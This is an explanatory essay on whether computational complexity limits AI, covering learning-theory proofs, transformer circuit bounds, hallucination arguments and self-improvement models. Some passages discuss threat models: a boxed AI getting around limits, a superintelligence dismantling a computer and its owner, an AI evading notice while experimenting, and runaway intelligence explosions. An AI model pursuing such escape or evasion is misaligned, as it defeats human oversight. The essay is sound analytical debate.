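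Real weather may be harder to predict than this example. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, double much faster than errors in large ones. If so, each improvement in instruments extends forecasts by less than the one before, and forecasts of daily weather may never reach beyond a few weeks. Averages can remain predictable for much longer, just as a casino can predict its profit for the year without being able to predict the next spin of a roulette wheel.

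The physicist's essay gives another example of missing information. An AI has one chance to guess a person's password after chatting with them for a week. If the password is ten random letters, the chat contains no clue to it, and the AI's chance of guessing it is 1 in 1.4 × 10¹⁴, however intelligent the AI is.

### Ways round a hard problem

Several readers objected that the password example works only because the AI can use nothing but the chat. Real systems have bugs, and an attacker can sometimes work out a key by measuring how long a computer takes to use it, without solving the mathematical problem that protects the key. Before Mythos attacked HAWK, Anthropic had used the model to find programming mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries. Exploiting such a mistake can be far easier than breaking the cipher.

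Another way to avoid a hard calculation is to run an experiment. Someone who needs the band gap of diamond, for example, can measure it. Researchers who want a new material often run a quick, rough calculation on thousands of candidates, then a more accurate one on the most promising, and make the best few in a laboratory. The calculations don't have to be accurate to 1%, because researchers use them only to choose what to test.

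Frequent correction can make long-range prediction unnecessary. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on its end will fall, because the direction depends on tiny differences in its starting angle. But a child can keep the broom upright on an open palm by moving their hand whenever it starts to tilt. In the temperature example, someone who could correct the error every two days would have to undo only one doubling each time. Such corrections require a way to influence the system, which nobody has for the weather.

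An agent can also avoid a hard problem by choosing another goal. *10 quick takes about AGI* expects some ciphers to defeat even a superintelligence, but questions whether that matters if the machine can take the computer and its owner apart atom by atom. It admits that the technology to do this might itself depend on solving a hard problem. To argue that it doesn't, it cites people's success at designing engines and processors, which is weak evidence about a technology nobody has built.

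The physicist complained that this kind of reply can't be refuted. If someone claims that an AI in a box could kill everyone within a minute using a burst of gamma rays, and a critic proves that it couldn't, the first person can always answer that the AI would think of something else. The complaint is fair, and anyone who argues that an AI could get around a limit should be able to describe how. But showing that one plan fails doesn't show that all of them do. One reader also pointed out that complexity theory can't rule out a machine as able as the mathematician Terence Tao, because Tao exists.

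Some goals can't be reached by any method. Suppose that someone encrypts a letter by combining each bit with a random bit from a key as long as the letter, uses the key only once, and then destroys every copy of the key and the original letter. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the encrypted text reveals nothing about the original except its length, because every possible letter of that length corresponds to some key. If no other trace of the contents survives, no machine can recover them, however much computing power it has. If the table above is roughly right, no machine can know today whether it will rain on a particular street in a hundred days either. Both goals require one exact piece of information that the machine can't get. There are usually many ways to become rich, cure a disease or win a war, so an obstacle to one of them matters less.

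Working around a hard problem also has drawbacks. The physicist argued that an AI forced to experiment would need laboratories, staff and time, would make mistakes, and would give people more chances to notice what it was doing. *10 quick takes about AGI* replies that a very capable system would need far fewer trials than people do. Both claims can be true, in which case hardness would slow such a machine down and make it easier to catch without limiting what it could eventually do.

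## Limits on learning and on language models

The fixed-size argument shows that a suitable program exists, but gives no way to find it. The mathematician Gil Kalai raised a related worry with Aaronson, that some efficient program might be able to pass the Turing test but take exponential resources to find. A computer could then simulate a brain efficiently, yet people might never write the program. The small size of brains doesn't answer this worry, which is about how hard the program is to find.

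Developers now find programs mostly by machine learning. They choose a general form, such as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, and a computer adjusts the numbers until the output fits a large set of examples. Kalai's worry then becomes about how much computation learning takes.

### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that human thinking is a form of computation, but offers a proof that nobody can, in practice, build a human-like mind by machine learning.

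They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and free use of every learning method, including ones nobody has invented. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, written as n bits, with a behaviour that a person might show in that situation. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, a smaller set B_s counts as human-like in situation s. Ingenia's task, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of at most K bits that satisfies

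Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The method needs to find such a program only with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can be very small, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Suppose five out of 100 behaviours are human-like in each situation, so guessing works 5% of the time. With n = 1,000 and ε(n) = 1/n, a program that succeeds 5.1% of the time is good enough.

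The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each example pairs a string x with a single bit y, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either an efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y from x, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. The problem is to find out which. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
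2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with x as the situation, y as the behaviour and K = k.
3. Run M several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will probably find one that beats a coin flip. If no program beats a coin flip, M can't find one. The test therefore reveals which case holds.

So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), which settled a question open since about 1990, implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is hard. Hirahara's translation from NP problems uses randomness, so the conclusion depends on the unproved assumption that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can't solve every problem in NP.

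Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call existing systems "decoys". They argue that if a system seems very human-like, its makers haven't tested it critically enough. They extend the conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way of making and joining the pieces would also be a fast way of making the whole.

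### The flaw in the proof

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found that the proof uses the letter D for two different things. He explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that D first stands for human behaviour, but in step 2 stands for any distribution that a polynomial-time algorithm can sample. Such a distribution need not have anything to do with people, so a method that learns human behaviour might fail on it without any contradiction.

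Requiring M to work on every distribution of this kind, as the paper's appendix does, fixes the proof. But then the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which theorists have known in some form since the 1980s.

The proof doesn't depend on the data coming from people. Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would imply that it is intractable to learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012, or even to separate dark pictures from light ones. The mistake resembles calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, without checking whether all its brackets have only two variables, which would make it easy to solve.

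Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, since Ingenia has better data than any real engineer. Guerzhoy replies that the better data makes the problem easier, but that they may also have made it harder by including distributions that no human could produce. The requirement that a polynomial-time algorithm can sample D would allow, for example, a population that mostly spoke in ungrammatical strings.

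To repair the proof, someone would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. Another option is to find a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn, such as encrypting messages with pen and paper, since good ciphers are unpredictable. But if the data include the written working, a machine can learn the procedure one step at a time, and if they include a program for the cipher, the task is probably easy. If the data leave out both the working and the secret key, learning is impossible, but another person couldn't predict the encrypted message either, so failing to predict it doesn't make a machine less human-like.

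A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the assumptions that make a learning method favour some patterns over others. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, so they don't have to learn to detect an edge separately in each place. The "no free lunch" theorems show that all methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method's success therefore depends on having a bias that suits the data, and nobody has ruled out a bias that suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that machine learning will produce a human-level mind.

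The critique, which seems decisive, appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorted other sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they assert and found that a surprising number are about learning. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could represent one, so the dispute is about whether training on text would produce it.

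Even a sound version of the theorem would be weak evidence of a limit on how intelligent machines can become. It would describe how the difficulty of learning grows with n, without giving an n at which learning becomes infeasible. It would also be about imitating people, and a program that proves theorems no person could prove does not imitate people well. Developers can train such programs by rewarding correct answers instead of human-like ones.

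### Functions that are hard to learn

Some functions really do seem to be unlearnable, and ciphers are the clearest examples. Consider a function that encrypts a 128-bit input with a secret AES key and outputs the first bit of the result. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, one for each key. A standard result of learning theory, which goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984, gives a number of random examples that is enough to pick out a good candidate:

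m = (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ).

Here |H| is the number of candidate functions, ε is the acceptable error rate, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. For the AES function, with an error rate of 1% and a failure chance of one in a thousand, m is about 9,600. With 99.9% probability, any key that fits that many examples will correctly predict at least 99% of new ones. The obstacle is therefore finding the key rather than getting enough data, because there are far too many keys to try.

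AES has a fixed key length, so theorists who study how running time grows with key length use pseudorandom functions instead. These are easy to compute with a secret key, but without the key no polynomial-time algorithm can tell their outputs from coin flips. A learner that predicted the outputs even slightly better than chance could tell them apart. If one-way functions exist, then pseudorandom functions do too, and no polynomial-time method can learn them.

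Michael Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989 that even finite-state machines can be hard to learn. A fast method that could always learn from random examples to predict which strings such a machine accepts could also break RSA. If the flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 turned out to make RSA easy to break, this proof would no longer show that these machines can be hard to learn, but the argument from one-way functions would still hold.

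These theorems all concern families of functions, because any single function has a trivial learner that ignores the data and always outputs the right program. A theorem can therefore show only that no method can learn a whole family. Cryptographers designed the families in these proofs as worst cases, where nearly right guesses don't help the learner. Nobody has shown that language, vision or science has this property.

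A function can also be hard for one method to learn and easy for another. In the subset parity problem, one player secretly picks some of the positions in a string of n bits and labels each string by whether it has an odd number of 1s in those positions. The other player commits in advance to a neural network and a way of training it by small adjustments. For large n, the training almost always fails, because a guess with one wrong position is right on exactly half of all strings, the same as a coin flip, so nothing indicates that the guess is close. Yet school algebra can solve the problem, because each example is a linear equation whose unknowns are the secret positions. For n = 100, slightly more than 100 examples and about a million steps are usually enough.

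Hirahara and Nanashima show that if NP problems were easy on typical inputs, as in Impagliazzo's imaginary world Heuristica, general learning algorithms would exist. One of them would predict the next symbol of a sequence, as language models do. Broad limits on learning therefore require some NP problems to be hard on typical inputs, which P ≠ NP is not known to imply.

### Evolution as a successful search

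Human intelligence exists, so some process produced it. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who thinks physics produced people, and that producing them is intractable if P ≠ NP, must accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to accept such a coincidence.

The dilemma leaves out the possibility that the general problem of producing intelligent organisms becomes intractable as it grows, but the one case evolution had to solve was feasible at its particular size. Evolution's success in that case therefore doesn't show how quickly the problem gets harder as it grows.

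Biologists estimate that something like 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived. If each had tested a different genome at random, they could have covered every DNA sequence of about 66 letters, but the human genome has about three billion. Evolution must therefore have built on partial successes, such as an eye that sees slightly better than its predecessor, rather than working by blind trial. It might also have been lucky, and our existence can't rule that out, because we could only observe a history that produced us. But luck is a poor explanation for much of the result, because eyes evolved many times, and crows and octopuses became clever separately from apes. Luck is harder to rule out for human language, which seems to have evolved only once.

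It is much less clear how much computation such a search takes. In a dispute about proteins, *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* objects that evolution was not a polynomial-time algorithm. It ran for billions of years with astronomical numbers of organisms working in parallel, so we can't infer much from its success about how hard a problem is. The objection is fair. A computer that simulated 10¹⁸ cells a second, at one operation each, would need about 300 trillion years to simulate 10⁴⁰ cells. Engineers therefore can't simply repeat evolution, but they may not need to, since most of those cells were microbes under no pressure to become intelligent, and engineers can plan ahead and copy ideas from brains.

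Learning in childhood is a second search, which takes far fewer resources than the first. A child learns to speak after hearing perhaps tens of millions of words, starting with a brain whose development is guided by a genome of less than a gigabyte. So learning a language is feasible with the right inductive bias, contrary to what van Rooij and colleagues claim about such capacities. The example of children doesn't show how hard it is to find a suitable bias for a machine.

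### One pass of a transformer

Other arguments are specific to the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists go through a fixed number of layers, and each layer updates every token's list using information from the others. After the last layer, the model picks the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

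The amount of computation a language model does in one pass depends on the length of the text, not the difficulty of the question. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) counted the operations in a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model performed 109,243,372,873 operations for any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed a number puzzle.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ in a single pass, provided that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with polynomially many gates and a fixed number of layers, including gates that test whether at least half of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can add, multiply and sort, but the number of steps they can carry out one after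 another stays the same however long the input is.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text lists a series of swaps. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that contains it. If they are right, no transformer can correctly work out where the ball ends up in one pass for lists of every length.

Like other asymptotic results, this one doesn't show that a real model will fail. A circuit can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. If each round took two layers, a model with 100 layers would have enough for 2⁵⁰ swaps, far more than any text contains. But training might not lead a model to use its layers this way.

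### Writing out the steps

The cup problem becomes easy if the model can write down where the ball is after each swap. Each new token then depends only on the last position and the next swap. The written positions serve as memory, and the number of consecutive steps is no longer fixed, because the model runs a new pass for each token.

Developers call this "chain of thought". In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much it helps. Some of their results assume a small change to the standard transformer design.

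| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Whatever any finite-state machine can decide, and some other problems |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

So a transformer that can write enough text can solve the same class of problems as any other computer limited to polynomial time. These theorems prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them, which is the worry Kalai raised.

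Tools let a model solve larger problems with less computation of its own. To multiply two large matrices, for example, a model can write a program of a few dozen tokens and have an ordinary processor run it. The processor may carry out a trillion steps with hardly any errors.

### Sikka and Sikka's argument

Sikka and Sikka draw a much more pessimistic conclusion. They estimate that running a language model takes about N²·d operations, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Their main theorem states that if a prompt contains a task of size n < N with complexity O(n³) or higher, a language model will "unavoidably hallucinate", as will an agent (a system that acts on its own to complete tasks) based on one. They support the theorem with Hartmanis and Stearns's hierarchy theorem. They add that one agent can't reliably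 check another's work on such tasks, and urge great care where accuracy matters.

The main gap in the argument is that it compares the computation in one pass, roughly N²·d, with the computation needed for the whole task. One pass yields only one token. One of the paper's examples is to list every string of k tokens from a given set. With two kinds of token and k = 10, the list has 1,024 strings, or 10,240 tokens, so a model makes 10,240 passes to write it out. A longer list takes more passes, so the total computation grows with the task.

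The theorem doesn't cover matrix multiplication, another of the paper's examples, even for a single pass. Two 100-by-100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so N is at least 20,000. With d = 3,072, as in the Llama model, N²·d is about 1.2 trillion, while the schoolbook method needs only a million multiplications. Matrix multiplication is also in TC⁰, so the bound on a single pass doesn't rule it out either.

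The hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems need more than quadratic time, but not that every task with a cubic algorithm does, so it doesn't fill these gaps. Even when a problem does need more time, a quadratic-time program must be wrong on some inputs but can be right on others. Sikka and Sikka deal with this by counting a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without properly carrying out the task. This makes their claim hard to test, much as Penrose's appeal to accident did for lookup tables.

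One argument against checking depends on the travelling salesman problem. Without bounds or shortcuts, confirming that a 20-city tour is the shortest means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others. But Bellman's method can confirm it in under half a second on an ordinary computer. For many other tasks, checking is much easier than solving.

Sikka and Sikka doubted that "reasoning" models, which write many intermediate tokens before they answer, escape the limit. Their first reason was that each step still has the same limited complexity. Merrill and Sabharwal's results show why this doesn't matter. Each step of a Turing machine is also trivial, but enough of them can compute anything computable. Sikka and Sikka's second reason was that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. That is true, but it is a limit on resources, which people can raise by paying for more tokens. Tasks that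 take exponentially many steps are also infeasible on every other kind of computer.

Sikka and Sikka also cite an experiment by researchers at Apple in which reasoning models collapsed on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves to transfer n discs from one peg to another. A small error rate is enough to cause this. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it completes the 1,023 moves for ten discs about 36% of the time, and almost never completes the 32,767 moves for 15. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave each move to a separate call to a language model and used voting among repeated calls to catch mistakes. This result fits Sikka and Sikka's concession that several models working together can do more than one.

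Older theorems show that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its running time. The proofs take any model and define the correct answers to be different from the ones it gives, the same trick Legg used to construct unpredictable sequences. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts these theorems but argues that they don't explain the errors people see in practice. A model can be wrong on infinitely many prompts even if the chance that anyone enters one of them is tiny.

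### The argument against agents in 2026

Agents in 2026 completed tasks that needed far more computation than one pass of a language model, including the attack on HAWK, OpenAI's October proofs and the factoring of the 896-bit number. For the factoring, Claude adapted the software, and graphics chips did the long calculation.

Sikka and Sikka could reply that these were combined systems, with processors, proof checkers and many model calls, and that they had allowed for such systems. But their theorem explicitly covers agents, and agents normally work this way. If the theorem applies only to a model that must answer at once, without writing out intermediate steps or using tools, it limits one way of using language models, not what machines built around them can do.

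The warning about accuracy has held up better than the theorem. The sign error in three of OpenAI's October papers is a good reason to check an agent's work with something other than the same model, but complexity theory isn't needed to explain the error, since people make such errors too.

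## What extra computing power buys

Critics who argue from complexity also assume that steep computing requirements keep the best agent only slightly ahead of its rivals, and that a slight lead brings only a slight advantage in the world. Whether the lead is small depends mostly on how fast the computation required for the agent's tasks grows with their size.

### A million times more computing power

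Suppose an agent can solve problems with up to 50 variables in the time it has, and its computing power then grows a millionfold. If the number of steps grows as n², where n is the number of variables, the limit rises by a factor of 1,000 (the square root of a million), to 50,000 variables. If the number of steps grows as 2ⁿ, the limit rises by only about 20 variables, to about 70, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

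| Cost | Largest size before | Largest size after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n² | 50 | 50,000 |
| n³ | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1.307ⁿ (the best practical bound for 3-SAT) | 50 | 101 |
| 2ⁿ | 50 | 70 |

The critics' premise is right for the bottom row but badly wrong for the top row. Anyone who relies on it has to show that their tasks belong near the bottom, and many practical tasks don't if a good approximate answer is enough.

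The table also keeps the algorithm fixed. An agent that can run 2⁵⁰ steps can try every assignment for 50 variables. If it switches to an algorithm that takes 1.307ⁿ steps for n variables, it can handle 129 variables on the same machine (ignoring slower-growing factors). That is a larger gain than it would get from a million times more hardware.

Reducing the constant factor in a program's running time has a similar effect to adding hardware. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that careful programming, good use of a processor's fast memory and specialised chips can make a program run orders of magnitude faster without changing its growth rate. Constant factors can also outweigh a better growth rate. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once tested four methods for finding the shortest way to connect all the points in a network. He expected the fastest to be an elegant method that examined much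 of the data only half as often, but it took two to three times as long as a much older method, mainly because of a large constant factor.

### Naam's model of self-improvement

Ramez Naam applied similar arithmetic to the design of AI in two posts for the novelist Charles Stross's blog. He argued against the "hard takeoff", in which each AI designs a better one, faster each time, until a godlike intelligence appears almost at once. Hertling (2014) replied soon afterwards in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*.

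Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing an AI grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Naam seems to assume that a system of level 2 can do two units of design work, and that reaching level L takes L² units. Two units would then produce a system of level √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of 2.

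But by that rule, a team of level 1 could never have built an AI of level 2, which takes four units of work. *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam's updated version of the first post, gives different figures. There, the AI designs a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself, the next gain is 19%, and the gains eventually add up to a doubling.

Naam gives no formula, but these figures fit one in which a system's level is the square root of the work spent designing it. Suppose the team does four units of work, which produces a level-2 system, and each later system does four units for each level it has reached. The level-2 system does eight units and produces a system of level √8, or 2.83. That system does 11.3 units and produces one of level 3.36. The process stops at level 4, because a level-4 system does 16 units of work, which produces only another level-4 system.

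A reader, Paul Baumbart, plotted the results for different kinds of difficulty, and Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless difficulty grows almost linearly. The table applies the reconstructed rule to several cases. "Level" means ability to do AI research, where the original team's level is 1.

| Difficulty of reaching level L | First three AIs | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L | 2, 4, 8 | None |
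| L^1.1 | 2, 3.76, 6.66 | 2,048 |
| L^1.5 | 2, 3.17, 4.32 | 8 |
| L² | 2, 2.83, 3.36 | 4 |
| e^L | 2, 2.69, 2.99 | 3.15 |

Naam is right that growth levels off in every row except the first. But the limit depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody knows. Even if difficulty grows exponentially, the last AI is about three times as capable as the entire team that built the first one.

### Which replies to Naam hold

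Branwen objects that a system can always "design" a successor that is 100% as intelligent by copying itself, which takes almost no effort. This refutes the 70% figure but not the updated version, in which no successor is worse than its designer.

Copying still matters there, because copies can share the work. If ten copies work together with no waste, the limit for quadratic difficulty rises from 4 to 40. But real researchers duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. Economists represent this by raising the number of researchers to a power of at most 1, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains. If the power is one half, it takes 100 copies to do the work of ten that waste nothing.

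Branwen next objects that the model holds resources fixed. Naam acknowledged that Baumbart's curves leave out the new hardware that becomes available over time. If hardware doubles with each generation and difficulty is quadratic, the level eventually doubles with each generation too. If difficulty is exponential, each doubling of hardware adds about 0.7 of a level, plus a small amount that shrinks as the level rises. The objection holds, but somebody has to build and pay for the hardware.

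Branwen also argues that a finite end point may lie far above human intelligence. I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who popularized the idea of an intelligence explosion, never said that intelligence had to grow forever. Branwen compares such an explosion to a runaway train, which escapes its operators without reaching the speed of light. This point is correct, so Naam's model can't show that machines will stay close to human level. But it is a weaker objection to Naam's own position, because Naam was arguing against sudden growth and accepted that human-level digital minds would be "a big deal".

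The ceiling also depends on an assumption that these replies don't address, that each system starts its design from nothing. If a successor instead needs only the additional work, the level-2 AI embodies four units of work and adds eight, for a total of 12, so its successor reaches level √12, or about 3.5. The levels then run 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and so on, and the gain per generation approaches 2. Difficulty is still quadratic, but there is no ceiling. AI companies often train a new model from scratch but keep their methods, software and data, so the truth probably lies between the two versions.

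*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches a similar result with the equation

dA/dt = k·Aʳ,

where A is the AI's capability and dA/dt is how fast it is improving. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is 0, capability rises in a straight line. If r is −1, so that improvement slows as the AI gets better, capability still grows as the square root of time and eventually passes any level. As with the sum that Yampolskiy cited against Walsh, returns diminish without imposing a ceiling.

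The same paper supports Naam on the main point. In the equation, capability becomes infinite by a definite date when r is greater than 1, but real systems improve in steps, and each step takes time. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff imagined digital researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster machines, they achieve the next doubling in one year, then in six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, however, the speed doubles every three months once that limit is reached. Naam's example was Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, yet the time each doubling took stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence against almost instant growth, but it is also an example of exponential progress on a problem that kept getting harder.

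*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) includes a harsher model than Naam's as one of three scenarios. In this "intelligence fizzle", w units of effort yield only log(w) units of improvement. A million units yield 13.8 (using natural logarithms), and reinvesting those 13.8 raises the yield by about 0.00001. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then accomplish only slightly more than one. Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence against this scenario, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. The comparison is, as he says, "incredibly oversimplified", but it does count against the harshest form of the fizzle.

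### Small leads and large consequences

Animal brains show that extra computing power can bring diminishing returns and still have enormous consequences. A fly has about 250,000 neurons, a mouse 71 million, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. Branwen notes that the mouse isn't 284 times as clever as the fly, and that the cat, with almost 11 times as many neurons as the mouse, isn't 11 times as good at hunting. Each added neuron seems to have brought less than the one before. Yet people, unlike cats, have remade the planet. Neuron counts are a crude measure of intelligence, since elephants have about three times as many neurons as people. Much of human power also comes from language and from knowledge that millions of people have accumulated, so the advantage of one human brain over one ape brain explains only part of it.

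Contests magnify small differences because the winner often takes everything. In chess, the Elo system gives a player who is d points stronger than an opponent an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the leading program of 2016, Komodo, had a rating of 3358. The gap of 476 points gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94. Branwen calculates that it would therefore win 99.8% of five-game matches.

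The 99.8% is the correct chance of winning at least three games out of five if Komodo wins 94% of games and loses the rest. But an expected score counts a draw as half a win, and draws are common between strong players. Komodo could also score 0.94 by winning 88% of its games and drawing 12%. It would then fail to win a five-game match only if all five games were draws, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. The mistake makes Branwen's example look weaker than it is. (Ratings for people and programs come mostly from separate pools of opponents, so the 476 points are themselves approximate.)

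A gap of 476 points isn't small, though, so a fairer test of the premise is a lead of 35 points, which gives an expected score of 0.55. The table ignores draws and assumes the games are independent.

| Games in the match | Stronger player's chance of winning it |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

The lead hardly matters over a few games but is decisive over a thousand. Similarly, an investor who earns 8% a year ends up about 59% richer after 50 years than one who earns 7%. Small advantages also multiply when success depends on several things. A scientist who is 10% better at each of five necessary skills may get 61% more done, since 1.1⁵ is about 1.61.

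These examples are evidence against the premise that slight leads have slight effects, but they don't show that slight leads generally have large ones. A 1% saving on delivery routes could raise the profits of a firm with thin margins by a third, but only until its rivals buy the same software. Some tasks leave almost nothing to gain, such as planning routes that are already within a tenth of a percent of the shortest possible. And many decisions are made only once, so luck can easily matter more than a 5% edge.

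### Speed and numbers

An AI could also have a large effect without being better than people at any single task. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers what happens if automation makes AI research ten times faster and changes nothing else. The curve of progress keeps its shape, but a decade of progress takes one year. This speedup is only a constant factor in terms of the scaling table, but it would make a very large difference to a government trying to write rules for the technology or a rival company a few months behind.

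Producing a human Go champion takes more than 15 years of training and millions of children to choose from, while a Go program can be copied in seconds. A program that could do a scientist's job could be copied just as quickly, so its owner could run as many copies as the available hardware allowed. Branwen therefore finds it hard to believe that human-level programs could outnumber people and still change little. That seems right even if none of them can solve a larger 3-SAT formula than a person with a computer can.

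Faster computing speeds up only the parts of a job that a computer can do. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argues that AI will produce many good hypotheses but that testing them in the real world will remain slow. If experiments take a tenth of a project's time and nobody can speed them up, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times faster. Copies of an AI can run experiments in parallel, but a drug trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years.

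### What benchmark scores show

A single benchmark is a poor guide to how capability grows, because models soon reach the top of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

to 1,324 results. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Models one, two and three units better score 73%, 88% and 95%. Equal gains in capability therefore add less and less to the score, so a flattening score does not mean that capability has stopped rising.

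On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly in a straight line, while developers' spending on computation grew exponentially. Ho and colleagues also compared capability with "time horizon", the length of the tasks, measured by how long people take over them, that a model completes at a given success rate. They found that

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

fits well. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. The same progress is therefore linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a report from April 2026, works with the logarithm of the time horizon for this reason.

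Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version of the measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. For models without reasoning, the rate was 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that September, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the index and was 0.84 units above it on the older scale. A yearly gain of 14 points therefore equals about 0.6 of the older units, which would multiply the time horizon almost ninefold if the formula for time horizons still holds.

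Reasoning models do more computation for each answer, so the faster rise suggests that computation at the time of use helps. It doesn't prove this, because developers also changed how they trained these models. A closer comparison is between OpenAI's standard models and their "Pro" versions, which work longer on each question. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points more than GPT-5.5, equal to about 11 weeks of progress at the current rate. The margins of error overlap, so the true difference could be smaller or larger.

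### Algorithms that need scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the benefits of better algorithms are hard to separate from those of better hardware, because many improvements save more computation the larger the training run is. Two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain that the paper reconstructs at 2023 levels of computing, measured on a logarithmic scale. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, and they adopted a better rule for dividing a training budget between a larger network and more text.

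The 88% is measured on a logarithmic scale, so if efficiency had improved a thousandfold in total, these two changes would have contributed a factor of about 440 and everything else together a factor of 2.3. The estimate relies on extrapolating from smaller experiments. If it is right, a clever idea is worth much less to someone who lacks the computing power to use it at scale.

Economists usually take capability to be A·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of computation used in training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explores an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once A reaches T, so capability can't exceed T². If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A any further adds nothing. An AI that discovered even better algorithms would have to wait for more hardware to benefit fully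 from them.

The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation of the evidence. Developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were expanding their computing power anyway. If hardware stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for ideas that work at a fixed scale, though nobody knows how many such ideas exist.

### Steady gains from exponential inputs

A critic can read these measurements as support for the bounding argument. Each time developers multiply their inputs, capability rises by a fixed amount, much as a millionfold increase in speed lets an exhaustive search handle 20 more variables. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* makes this case for data. It supposes that AI companies have already used a tenth of all books and web pages. If models need exponentially more text for linear gains, using the remaining nine tenths would provide only one more tenfold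 increase. The post expected AI to level off "quite soon", at about the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything people have written.

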